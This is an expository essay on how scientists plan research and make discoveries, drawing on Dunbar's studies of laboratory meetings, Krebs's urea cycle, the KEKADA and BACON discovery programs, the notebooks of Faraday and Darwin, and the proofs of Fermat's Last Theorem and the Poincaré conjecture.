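Dunbar and Baker also counted surprises at the four immunology laboratory meetings that Baker analysed. An experiment usually has several conditions, such as treated and untreated cells, and the coders classified each condition's result separately. Of the 70 conditions in Dunbar's chapter, 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected results and 30 were *exploratory*, meaning that the scientist made no prediction and ran them to see what would happen.

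Magazines have reported an unexpected share higher than 18 out of 70, or 26 percent. Wired put it at more than 50 percent of the data, and over 75 percent in some laboratories, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *The Neuroscience of Screwing Up*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure* put it at more than 50 percent of the *experiments*, and Dunbar used that version himself in a talk that Times Higher Education covered.

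The figure most likely comes from a larger count that Dunbar later published with Fugelsang, Stein and others in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004). The count covered 12 meetings from three laboratories, with 165 experiments and 417 results, of which 223 were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. It had no category for exploratory results, which made up 43% of the conditions in Dunbar's chapter.

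| Count | Surprising | As predicted | No prediction | Surprising, as a share of all | Surprising, where there was a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 4 meetings | 27 | 22 | 21 | 39% | 55% |
| Dunbar's chapter, same 4 meetings | 18 | 22 | 30 | 26% | 45% |
| Fugelsang and colleagues, 12 meetings | 223 | 194 | not counted | – | 53% |

Baker's thesis reports 27 surprises and Dunbar's chapter reports 18, although both describe the same 70 conditions. Baker explains that the scientist had stated a hypothesis about the condition in only 18 of the 27 cases. If Dunbar later moved the other nine into the exploratory group, that would exactly account for the difference between her 21 exploratory conditions and his 30. She also found that two-thirds of the experiments contained at least one surprising condition, which might be what Dunbar meant by more than half of the experiments.

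So when the scientists had made a prediction, roughly half of the results contradicted or exceeded it. That is still a lot, but some of these results were only mildly unexpected. In one case, a scientist predicted that a molecule would protect animals from radiation, and it protected them much better than he had expected. Eight of the 18 surprises in the chapter were consistent with the scientist's hypothesis in this way. There is no such count for the 75% figure, because Fugelsang and colleagues pooled their three laboratories.

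Scientists in the immunology laboratory made no prediction for at least a third of their conditions. Baker thought that scientists tended to run these conditions early in a project. One researcher believed that some molecule in a particular class must make cells bind to tissue, so he tried several to see which would bind. He knew enough to choose the class but not the molecule, much like the chemist in Campbell's theory who has 20 compounds left to test.

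### What the scientists did about it

The immunologists talked far more about surprises than about expected results, and a handful of findings took up most of the discussion. Dunbar reports 176 exchanges between the presenter and the rest of the group about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. In Baker's thesis, the 176 cover all 27 surprises and include some double-counting, so there were on average at most six or seven exchanges per surprise, compared with about one per expected result.

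Of the 10 surprises that contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, 8 led somebody to propose a new hypothesis. Of the 8 surprises that were consistent with the scientist's hypothesis, 4 did, though with numbers this small the difference could be chance. No expected result led to a new hypothesis. Baker also counted 161 stretches of reasoning that used surprises to build theory and 18 that tried to explain them away.

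Fugelsang and colleagues found scientists behaving more like Wason's students, who kept testing the rule they already believed in the 2-4-6 task. When a result contradicted a prediction, the scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, in 196 of 223 cases, and offered a theoretical explanation in the other 27. They followed up 154 of these surprises with further experiments, and 84 came out the same way again. Only then did they usually turn to theory, which they used to explain 51 of the 84. They blamed the method for the other 33.

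The two studies differ partly because they counted different things. Baker counted stretches of talk, so a finding discussed for half an hour counts many times, while Fugelsang and colleagues counted each result once. The studies also seem to have covered different groups, since Fugelsang and colleagues' three laboratories worked on bacteria, parasites and viruses, like the smaller laboratories in Dunbar's study. Baker had also chosen one of her two presenters because he made an important discovery at one of the meetings. The larger count is the better guide to how scientists usually respond to a surprise.

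Blaming the method first was sensible. Of the 154 surprises that scientists checked, 70 did not recur. Some checks used a modified method, so not all 70 were mistakes, but a laboratory that revised its theory after every odd result would often have done so unnecessarily. In a follow-up experiment, 32 volunteers judged from a series of patients whether a pill caused happiness. At first, the strength of the data affected their ratings less when they had read that the pill could not plausibly have that effect. By the fortieth patient, this difference was no longer statistically detectable.

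Dunbar found that scientists ignored a surprise early in a project if it contradicted only an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an assumption they had added to get the experiment to work. They pursued an early surprise if it contradicted a central belief of the field, and they attended to any surprise that came late. Baker adds that they rarely theorized about odd results in control conditions, which are included for comparison. She warns that this can backfire, because an odd control result may mean the whole experiment has gone wrong. Sometimes nobody at the meeting could think of anything to say about a result.

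One researcher wanted to cure a disease, so he did not pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications. Dunbar's genetics students had also let a goal steer them away from the most informative result, but this researcher had a better reason. The computer program KEKADA always follows up surprises first, and Baker doubts that a real laboratory could, since each follow-up would produce more surprises. Scientists therefore have to choose which surprises to pursue, and a goal is one reasonable basis for choosing.

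Colleagues helped by disagreeing, whereas a student working alone on Wason's puzzle had nobody to suggest that her rule was too narrow. At one meeting of the HIV laboratory, a post-doc drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. The others narrowed three of them, broadened one, replaced two and rejected one. In that laboratory, 30% of the inferences combined contributions from more than one person.

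### A discovery on tape

Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened in the immunology laboratory. He changed the names of the diseases and mechanisms to keep the laboratory anonymous, so outsiders can't check the biology or find out how well the idea held up.

1. About twenty years earlier, a researcher had noticed that a disease in rabbits resembled a human autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body. A post-doc wanted to know how immune cells called B-cells cause the disease. He studied it in hamsters because his laboratory had facilities for them that few others had.
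2. He compared two conditions, one that caused disease in the heart and one that caused a different disease in the joints. Everyone assumed that the B-cells behind each disease went only to their own organ and started the disease there.
3. He found both kinds of B-cell in both places. He presented this at a meeting one May afternoon and said he didn't know how it had happened.
4. The head of the laboratory asked a narrower question: what did the two kinds have in common that would let them into the heart? The post-doc remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a chemical feature that both might share.
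5. The head and several post-docs built an explanation on this, but it did not account for some of the other results.
6. They tried again, and concluded that getting into an organ and starting a disease there must be two separate mechanisms. Until then, the field had treated them as one.
7. Another post-doc applied the two mechanisms to the human disease, and the group adjusted the model to fit. It now had implications for whole classes of autoimmune disease. Everyone realized what had happened and shouted with excitement.

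People then suggested further experiments, and one post-doc explained why a rival laboratory had missed the idea.

The post-doc wanted to find out how B-cells cause the disease and had planned the experiment in detail, with a definite prediction. The plan mattered because he saw that the cells were in the wrong places only by comparing two conditions against a shared belief about where the cells belonged. In the talk that Times Higher Education covered, Dunbar argued that the results scientists call unexpected follow directly from how they ran the experiment.

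He is right about the result, but nobody had set out to split one mechanism into two, and nobody could have listed that new idea as a step in a plan. It came from a pointed question, a remembered experiment and much inference, all within one meeting. The laboratory had planned the meeting itself, though. A group that discusses its data every week, with people who know different experiments, has arranged for someone to examine its surprises even though it can't know in advance what they will be.

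In the same talk, Dunbar said he had never seen scientists suddenly propose a theory on the basis of one unexpected finding. The hamster discovery is nearly an exception, though the group also had other results to fit.

One week after the discovery, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the post-doc how he had made it. The post-doc never mentioned the analogies people had made in the meeting, or that his colleagues had done part of the reasoning. He had no obvious reason to hide this, since Dunbar had been in the room with a tape recorder. A historian with only his testimony would have described him working out the answer alone, and might well have called it a flash of insight.

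### How far ahead the laboratories planned

Dunbar asked the head of each laboratory about plans for the coming year, and he had the grant proposals. His chapter doesn't compare these plans with what the laboratories actually did, which would have been very useful. The limited evidence available suggests that scientists planned sequences of a few experiments. Fugelsang and colleagues say that when a result matched the prediction, scientists typically went on to the next step in a series they were planning, and when it didn't, they stopped to work out why.

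As a rough estimate, if 47% of results come out as predicted and each is independent of the others, a series of five experiments will go entirely as predicted about 2% of the time. Real results are not independent, and many surprises are too small to upset a plan, so a plan's chance of surviving five experiments is surely higher. But a scientist who planned twenty experiments in detail would probably waste most of the effort.

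When scientists changed their plans, they usually kept their goals. Baker found that they mostly tried another method or modified their theory, often by adding detail to a vague one. They abandoned a theory outright only twice in the four meetings and rarely switched to a new line of research. Dunbar's year of observation was too short to show whether goals drift over a career, or whether any of the scientists were following a ten-year plan.

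Dunbar thinks the four laboratory heads stood out because they took risks. They chose hard topics with few ready-made techniques, and ran both safe and risky experiments. This is plausible, but he selected them for being successful, so he would have left out biologists who took the same risks and failed. He saw similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities, so the style of reasoning may not explain why some laboratories become famous.

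### Other observers

Researchers have also observed scientists who, unlike molecular biologists, lacked standard techniques and could not repeat most experiments. Christian Schunn and his colleagues studied recorded conversations among the scientists of the Mars rover mission that landed in 2004. The rovers were too far away to steer directly, so the team sent instructions for one Martian day at a time and then waited for the results. Schunn's group found that the scientists tended to draw analogies just after they had expressed more uncertainty than usual, and that their uncertainty then returned to its normal level. This fits Dunbar's finding that scientists use analogies routinely, though the drop in expressed uncertainty does not show that their conclusions were right.

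Nancy Nersessian, a physicist who became a philosopher, observed bioengineering laboratories over several years. *How Do Scientists Think?* (Nersessian, 2024) argues that experiments with volunteers leave out the work of formulating a problem, finding a method and building the equipment. She says that problems at the frontier are ill-defined and that scientists create their working environment "as the research moves along". One group she followed grew networks of living neurons in a dish and hoped to get them to learn. The researchers started by stimulating the neurons to see how they would respond. Later, one of them built a computer simulation of the dish, which let the group see patterns of activity they had not been able to pick out before, and they developed new concepts to describe these patterns.

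In Simon and Newell's terms, these researchers were constructing the problem space while they searched it. Someone doing that can have a distant goal but can't plan a route to it, because the moves she will need don't exist yet. The group could not have planned to look for the new patterns before it had the simulation.

Anthropologists and sociologists had gone into laboratories before the psychologists. Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in the mid-1970s in the Salk Institute laboratory of Roger Guillemin, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described how a claim turns into a fact as other scientists stop attaching names and doubts to it, so that readers lose sight of the circumstances in which it was first made. Latour and Woolgar thought this happened in public, through papers and arguments, while Dunbar found that the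 scientists themselves lost track of the circumstances within a week.

Karin Knorr-Cetina, another sociologist, observed plant-protein researchers in Berkeley at about the same time. In *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981) she called scientists opportunistic. They notice what their instruments, materials and colleagues make possible and adapt their projects to it. Their papers then present the result as the answer to a question they had asked from the start. Dunbar's post-doc likewise took up hamsters because his laboratory had the facilities.

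Knorr-Cetina's description is good, but opportunism doesn't exclude planning. The post-doc chose the hamsters as a means to his goal, which is goal-directed planning over a short period. Her cases are harder to reconcile with planning when the opportunity also changed the goal. Finding out how often that happens would require recording each project's goal at the start and checking it every few months. Of these studies, Dunbar's came closest to this, with interviews before and after each meeting.

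## Discoveries reconstructed from notebooks

The post-doc Dunbar studied forgot within a week how much his colleagues had contributed to his discovery, so a scientist writing a memoir decades later is unlikely to remember more accurately. A dated notebook records the order of events, so a historian can see which experiment came first, how long a dead end lasted, and whether an idea came before or after the result that supposedly prompted it. The scientist also wrote the entries before knowing how the work would turn out, and could not have shaped them to fit the outcome.

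Laboratory notebooks typically list materials, quantities and readings, but seldom the reasons for choosing them. Scientists also rarely record conversations or ideas they drop the same morning. Historians therefore combine notebooks with letters, papers and interviews, although these sources have some of the faults that historians use notebooks to avoid.

### Krebs and the urea cycle

Mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen mainly as urea, which the liver makes from ammonia and carbon dioxide. In 1932, the German doctor and biochemist Hans Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit worked out how it does this. The historian Frederic Holmes, in *Hans Krebs*, reconstructed the work from a complete set of Krebs's key laboratory notebooks and five years of interviews with him. The notebooks matter because Krebs's own lecture on the discovery dates from 1973, four decades later, according to a catalogue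 of his papers from the Centre for Scientific Archives.

Krebs moved to Freiburg in April 1931. According to ChemistryViews, he had to look after all the patients in a ward, but he also had a laboratory for his own research for the first time. He brought a method from Otto Warburg's laboratory in Berlin for keeping thin slices of living tissue in a fluid and measuring what they consumed and produced. Krebs wanted to use it to find out how tissues build up substances, and urea was a good first case because it was easy to measure.

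That was his standing goal, but it didn't include the steps for reaching it. His working plan was to add candidate substances to liver slices and measure the urea. Each experiment took only hours, so he could use one week's results to choose the next week's experiments.

In November 1931 Krebs and Henseleit tried ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia. Unexpectedly, the liver made urea much faster than with ammonia alone. The ornithine might have been supplying nitrogen for the urea. They tried related compounds, which did not have the same effect, and then much smaller amounts of ornithine. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs*, one molecule of ornithine could promote the formation of about 20 molecules of urea. Ornithine and urea each contain two nitrogen atoms per molecule, so the ornithine could have supplied the nitrogen for only one of those 20.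 It therefore had to be a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

Chemists had known since 1904 that an enzyme called arginase splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea. By the spring of 1932 Krebs had realized that if the liver could turn ornithine back into arginine, the same ornithine could go round again and again:

1. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to make citrulline and water.
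2. Citrulline combines with more ammonia to make arginine and water.
3. Arginine reacts with water to make urea and ornithine, which returns to step 1.

Hans Krebs added citrulline to the urea cycle last, because turning ornithine into arginine seemed too large a change for a single reaction. The urea cycle was the first metabolic cycle anyone had demonstrated.

The goal was Krebs's own, and he kept it throughout, but he planned only days or weeks ahead. The ornithine result changed his plans from surveying many substances to studying one. Two steps could count as decisive. The first was the ornithine result, which he had not expected, though it came from a search he had planned. About five months later, he arrived at the cycle by connecting that result with a reaction he already knew, which is close to recognition. He could not have set out to find a cycle, because no one had yet shown that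 metabolism contained any.

### A program that follows surprises

In 1988 Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon published a computer program, KEKADA, that models this episode. They took its rules from the record of what Krebs did. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe how it works:

1. The user gives the program a surprising result, together with what the program should have expected.
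2. Rules called hypothesis generators propose explanations, and a ranking scheme picks one.
3. Other rules propose experiments to test it, and set an expected range for each result. The program might expect urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units, for example.
4. The user supplies the results.
5. If a result falls outside its range, the program drops whatever it was doing and returns to step 2 with the new surprise. Otherwise it adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and carries on.

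Most of the hypotheses come from five general strategies. The program tries to make the effect bigger, checks whether similar substances also produce it, removes ingredients one at a time, breaks the process into parts, and looks for links with other odd results.

Another of Krebs's problems, from 1933, shows how far this can lead from the starting point. Kulkarni and Simon gave the program the finding that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices. The program failed to magnify the effect, then found that other amino acids also produce ammonia and that the reaction uses oxygen. While it was collecting routine data on more amino acids, glutamic acid produced less of one product than expected. To find out why, the program added arsenite, a poison that blocks some reactions. It predicted that the output of ammonia would stay the same, but the output rose. One possible explanation was that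 a side reaction was using up ammonia, so the program tried glutamic acid and ammonia together and obtained glutamine, which had no known role in metabolism at the time.

The program never had glutamine as a goal in this run. It reached glutamine through three surprises, planning one batch of experiments at a time and never going back to an earlier goal. Kulkarni and Simon admit that the strategy is counterintuitive but report that it worked well on the problems they tried.

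They also consider the program a good match for Krebs's behaviour, though this is less impressive because they built its rules from that behaviour. Their better evidence is that the program also rediscovered the structure of alcohol and the production of electric currents by magnetism, and that 31 of its 43 rules were useful on more than one problem. They concede in the original paper, *The processes of scientific discovery*, that the program does not capture the full detail of the history. Gerd Graßhoff, who used Krebs's notebooks to study the same discovery with a colleague, judged the program rather harshly.

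The user supplies the first surprising finding and every experimental result, so the program never has to find a problem worth working on or determine whether an odd reading came from an experimental error, such as a dirty flask. Dunbar's biologists spent much of their time checking for such errors. Kulkarni and Simon themselves say that the system in its present form "would not be a good experimental scientist".

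### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, an earlier program from Simon's group, looks for laws in tables of numbers. It uses a few rules for combining columns and does not follow up surprises. It multiplies two quantities if one rises while the other falls, and divides one by the other if both rise together. It adds the result as a new column and repeats the process until a column is constant.

In 1618 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler found that the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to go round. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, show how the program gets there from three invented planets, with D for distance and P for period:

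| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

Distance D and period P rise together, so the program divides D by P, and D/P falls. Because D rises while D/P falls, it multiplies them to get D²/P, which rises. P also rises, so it divides D²/P by P to get D²/P², which falls. Multiplying that by D gives D³/P², which equals 1 in every row. The law holds for real planets too. Saturn is 9.539 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes about 29.46 years to orbit it, so D³ and P² both come to about 868.

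The program plans no more than one column ahead at any step of this derivation, and nothing in it specifies what kind of law it will find. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) called Kepler's law a product of "pure Baconian induction", meaning that it was derived from the data without a theory.

The philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer disagrees in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law. He believed that God had built the universe on geometrical and musical proportions, so he took ratios from geometry and music and compared them with the observations. The right proportion came to him on 8 March 1618. He rejected it after making an error in checking it, then returned to it on 15 May.

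Heeffer also points out that the formula P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits the three invented planets perfectly. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because some quadratic fits almost any three points, and this one would give Mercury a year of negative length. A later version of BACON worked on six real planets.

His case about the bending of light is stronger. The program found the sine law of refraction from a table that already contained sines. The standard table in Kepler's day went back to Ptolemy, and in it each ten-degree step in the incoming angle adds exactly half a degree less to the outgoing angle than the step before. Somebody had evidently smoothed the measurements to fit that pattern. A program that searched this table for regularities would have found the pattern instead of the sine law.

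The most important objection is still that people framed the problem for Simon's programs. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, explain that the user of a later version tells it which quantities to relate and which forms of law to consider. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, complain that BACON and similar programs start from hand-coded representations and so skip making sense of a confusing situation. Kepler had to choose average distance and period as the two numbers to compare from everything he knew about planets.

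An experiment with people helps show how much that decision mattered. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people Kepler's distances and periods without telling them what the numbers were. Four found his law and a fifth came close, using rules much like BACON's. Since four people could find the law from the right two columns, choosing those columns was probably the hard part. Langley and colleagues said they wanted to show how discoveries could have been made, not to explain the historical details. BACON therefore supports Simon's view that short steps and simple rules can lead from data to a law, but it doesn't explain how Kepler came to look at that data.

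### Faraday's diary

The English experimenter Michael Faraday kept a laboratory diary for about forty years. From 1832 he numbered its paragraphs, and the count eventually passed 16,000. In 1822, two years after Ørsted had shown that a current moves a magnet, Faraday wrote himself a reminder to convert magnetism into electricity. He tried several times in the 1820s and failed.

On 29 August 1831 Faraday wound two separate coils of wire on an iron ring, connected one to a battery, and watched a compass needle near a wire from the other. The needle jerked when he connected the battery, settled back, and jerked again when he disconnected it. People looking for such an effect had generally expected a steady current, but this one lasted only while the current in the first coil was changing. By the end of October he had produced a current by pushing a magnet into a coil, and a continuous one by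 turning a copper disc between the poles of a large magnet.

The psychologist Ryan Tweney studied the diary entries on this work and found that Faraday tended to look for confirmation while an idea was new, setting contrary results aside, and to look for refutations later. Wason's students also looked for confirmation, but the habit served Faraday better, partly because many of his early failures came from weak apparatus and partly because he did go on to look for refutations. The historian David Gooding rebuilt the equipment for some of Faraday's 1821 experiments, repeated them, and found that the written entries leave out much of the handling.

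The historian Friedrich Steinle uses Faraday as an example of what he calls *exploratory experimentation*. The experimenter varies many conditions, finds out which ones are necessary, and looks for rules connecting them, often inventing new concepts to state the rules. This is more systematic than just running an experiment without a prediction. Steinle thinks it is typical of fields that have no settled concepts yet. Faraday's work on induction ended in such a rule, which relates the current to the way a wire cuts across the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. Ørsted's experiments of July 1820 fit the description too.

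Exploration in this sense involves planning. The experimenter can decide in advance to change the metal, the wire's length and the battery's strength in turn, and can justify each choice, without being able to predict the result. KEKADA's strategies of magnifying an effect and removing ingredients one by one are simple versions of this planned exploration, and they were enough for the program to rediscover induction once its user had supplied the first odd result.

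Faraday held his goal for nine years but worked on it only occasionally before 1831. His diary shows him planning a few experiments ahead. He changed direction when the current turned out to be brief. An instrument, the iron ring, produced the decisive result by strengthening an effect that his earlier setups had been too weak to reveal.

### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he had "worked on true Baconian principles, and without any theory collected facts". But his first notebook on the transmutation of species, as he called evolution, which he opened in July 1837, is full of theory from the opening pages. One early idea, which he dropped within months, was that simple living things keep arising from dead matter and that the species descended from them have a limited lifespan.

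On 28 September 1838 Darwin wrote down his response to Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food. If other species do the same, most of their offspring must die, and those with useful variations will survive more often. Darwin later said this was when he at last had a theory to work with.

The psychologist Howard Gruber, who studied the notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974), thought Darwin's insight on reading Malthus was less sudden than Darwin remembered. Darwin had already written about variation, inheritance, breeders' selection and struggle between species, and had come close to the idea more than once. He did not treat the Malthus entry as a triumph at the time, and went on to other subjects. Gruber saw the discovery as a system of ideas that grew slowly while Darwin pursued several related projects at once. Darwin cut pages out of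 his notebooks to use in later work, so scholars had to find the missing pages before they could follow the sequence of his ideas.

Darwin worked on the question of how species originate for more than twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He planned what to read, ask or observe next, and sent breeders lists of questions, but his notebooks contain no plan that led to natural selection. He changed direction when his theories failed. He took the decisive idea from Malthus's book on human population, which he said he had read for amusement, and he could use it because of what he had already worked out.

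### Long goals and short plans

| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs, 1931–32 | Krebs, with Henseleit helping | Days or weeks | The ornithine result | An unexpected result, then recognition |
| Faraday, 1822–31 | Faraday | A few experiments | A current that lasted only a moment | An instrument, then systematic variation |
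| Darwin, 1837–59 | Darwin | The next reading, question or observation | Theories that failed | A book on another subject, then recognition |

All three kept their goals much longer than any of their plans. As with Dunbar's biologists, the goals helped them choose which surprises to pursue. A chemist with no interest in urea might have noted the ornithine result and moved on, and a needle that twitches and settles back is easy to ignore.

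But a notebook records work day by day, so it tends to make any research look like a series of short plans. A scientist who had a five-year plan might have kept it in letters or in his head. The interviews with Krebs could correct for this only as far as he could remember. All three men could also change course easily. Faraday could rewind a coil in an afternoon, and Darwin set his own schedule, whereas someone who needs a ship or a large machine has to commit to a plan years in advance.

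Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. Libraries kept these notebooks, and historians study them, because the three men succeeded. The three cases are enough to show that people have made major discoveries without a long plan, but even thirty couldn't show that holding a goal for years improves the odds, because almost nobody has studied the notebooks of the people who tried to get electricity out of magnetism in the 1820s and never succeeded.

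## Long-range plans in mathematical proofs

Krebs, Faraday and Darwin could plan only a little way ahead because each step depended on what the last one revealed. If long plans work anywhere, they should work in mathematics, because mathematicians can state a goal exactly and a theorem stays proved. They can also prove that one statement would follow from another before anybody knows whether either is true. This is called a *reduction*, and it lets them prove the last step of a plan before working on the earlier ones.

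### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody proved it until the British mathematician Andrew Wiles did in 1994, starting from a reduction that others had made.

The reduction involves *elliptic curves*, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². In arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 7, this one has nine solutions, plus a "point at infinity" that mathematicians add, which makes ten. Subtracting that count from 7 + 1 gives −2. The same sum for 5, where there are five points, gives 1. Now multiply out this product:

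q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)²… × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²… = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

The coefficient of q⁵ is 1, that of q⁷ is −2, and the match continues for the other primes. The series is a *modular form*, a highly symmetric function, and an elliptic curve is *modular* if some modular form gives its counts in this way. Work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s and 1960s led to the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

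In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce a curve that is not modular. Rognes (2016), in *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I*, gives the curve as y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), where the exponent p is prime. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing from the argument, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. If Frey's curve were modular, there would also be a kind of modular form that a simple check shows cannot exist. So proving the conjecture that curves like Frey's are modular, for a large class called semistable curves, would also prove Fermat's theorem.

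Wiles began at once and worked mostly in secret for seven years. In the introduction to *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) gave an unusually frank account of what he tried and when.

Wiles planned to determine a curve's counts from information about them modulo 3, then 9, then 27 and so on. He first tried the powers of 2, hoping "rather naively" that techniques from Iwasawa theory, his speciality, would work. After several months he realized that 3 was better, because a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already provided the first step. In the late 1980s he restated the problem as a comparison of two algebraic systems called rings. One describes every permitted way to extend that first step to higher powers of 3, and the other describes the extensions that come from modular forms. If the two rings are the same, every permitted extension comes from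 a modular form.

For a long time the new version looked no easier, until Wiles found in the spring of 1991 that he could compare the rings using just two numerical invariants. He got the idea partly from a paper on commutative algebra that had struck him years earlier. He then had to bound the size of an object called a Selmer group. He made some progress with a method that used carefully chosen auxiliary primes, but in August 1991 he learned of a construction by Matthias Flach, found it more promising and dropped his own approach.

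By the autumn of 1992, Wiles thought he had extended Flach's method far enough. His argument still failed for curves whose information modulo 3 was degenerate. In May 1993, while reading a paper by Barry Mazur, he saw how to deal with them. He could find a second curve that agreed with such a curve modulo 5 and that he could already prove modular, then use 5 in place of 3. On 23 June he announced the theorem at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, as *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* describes.

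Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie then read the extension of Flach's method, and their questions led Wiles to discover that it was incomplete. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994. When they could not repair the argument, they tried to devise a new one using the prime 2, but were stuck by the end of August. Taylor still hoped to save the extension of Flach's method, so in September Wiles took one last look at it, if only to state precisely what was wrong. On 19 September he saw "in a flash" that a result Ehud de Shalit had explained to him in Cambridge could complete the approach he had dropped in 1991.

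Wiles's insight came in a flash, as Poincaré's did on the omnibus, but Wiles was at his desk trying to work out why his method had failed. He had also unknowingly prepared for it that February, when he lectured on part of his older work at Henri Darmon's urging and switched "almost unconsciously" to the auxiliary primes that the repair would need.

Wiles kept one goal for eight years but changed his method several times. He later described the repair as the conclusion of a long process of replacing Iwasawa theory with auxiliary primes. His own dates make the work seem less directed, since he says he did not think about the old approach for most of three years. The gap did little damage to the rest of the proof, and Ribet's reduction, the comparison of rings and the trick with 5 still held. A biologist who lost a central result might have been able to keep less of the surrounding work.

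### Hamilton's programme and Perelman's completion

In 1904 Poincaré asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. The Poincaré conjecture is that it must. In the late 1970s William Thurston proposed the much broader *geometrization conjecture*, that any closed three-dimensional space can be cut along spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. Poincaré's conjecture would follow from Thurston's.

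The American mathematician Richard Hamilton wanted to prove these conjectures with an equation that smooths out curvature, much as heat evens out along a metal bar. In a lecture recorded as TIB's *The Poincaré Conjecture*, he recalled first hearing such a suggestion in a seminar at Cornell, about ten years before he thought seriously about it. His equation, the *Ricci flow*, is

dg/dt = −2 Ric

where g is the rule for measuring distances in the space and Ric is a measure of its curvature. Regions that curve like a sphere shrink, and regions that curve like a saddle expand. A three-dimensional sphere of radius 1 has Ric = 2g, so at time t its radius is √(1 − 4t), and it vanishes at t = 1/4.

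Hamilton proved that if the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere at the start, the space becomes round as it shrinks. Other spaces can develop a thin neck that pinches off, where the curvature becomes infinite and the equation breaks down. Shing-Tung Yau pointed out to him that the pinching could be useful, because it would cut the space along spheres, as geometrization requires. The programme then had four parts:

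1. Run the flow from any starting shape.
2. Just before a neck pinches off, cut it out, cap the ends and continue.
3. Show that finitely many such surgeries are enough.
4. Show that what is left separates into Thurston's pieces.

Hamilton had already proved a result that, like Ribet's theorem, was a reduction. It established much of part 4, assuming that the flow has no singularities and that the suitably rescaled curvature stays bounded.

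Chow's *A Survey of Hamilton's Program for the Ricci Flow on 3-manifolds* (2002) describes the plan as it stood just before anyone had absorbed the work that completed it. Much of its account of parts 2 and 3 concerns what mathematicians expected to happen. Chow makes "the big assumption" that the space does not collapse, and reports that Hamilton thought the fundamental missing tool was a general Harnack inequality, which would limit how much the curvature can differ between nearby points and times. Michael Anderson's *Geometrization of 3-Manifolds via the Ricci Flow* (2004) lists three open problems: ruling out collapse, handling curvature that grows at different rates in different places, and relating the singularities to the shape of the whole space.

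Collapse matters because mathematicians study a singularity by magnifying the space around it. A very thin tube can have almost no curvature and almost no volume, and magnifying it may not produce a three-dimensional picture.

Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, ruled out collapse in a paper that he posted in November 2002. Perelman, in *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, begins with the quantity

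F = ∫ (R + |∇f|²) e⁻ᶠ dV

where R is the total curvature at a point and f is an auxiliary function that changes along with the space. Its rate of change is 2∫ |Ric + ∇∇f|² e⁻ᶠ dV, which cannot be negative because it adds up squares. So F never falls. For the proof he needed a more elaborate version that takes account of scale, which he called an entropy:

1. Suppose the space has almost collapsed near some point at a late time. Choose f to concentrate on that point, and the entropy will be hugely negative.
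2. Since the entropy never falls as time passes, it must have been at least as negative at the start.
3. But the starting shape is smooth, which puts a fixed limit on how negative the entropy could have been. So the collapse is impossible.

Hamilton said in the lecture that he had "clawed by my fingernails" to prove this in a few special cases. Perelman then described what the space looks like wherever the curvature is very large, which dealt with Anderson's second problem. A general form of the Harnack inequality more or less follows from this description, so Perelman obtained near the end the tool Hamilton had hoped to start from.

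For the surgery, Perelman used several of Hamilton's results. He could not prove that the rescaled curvature stays bounded, as Hamilton had hoped, but he found that he did not need the bound. Where it might fail, the space collapses in a way that he could handle with his earlier work in another branch of geometry. According to *Notes on Perelman's papers*, a detailed commentary, mathematicians had previously needed the bound even for flows without singularities.

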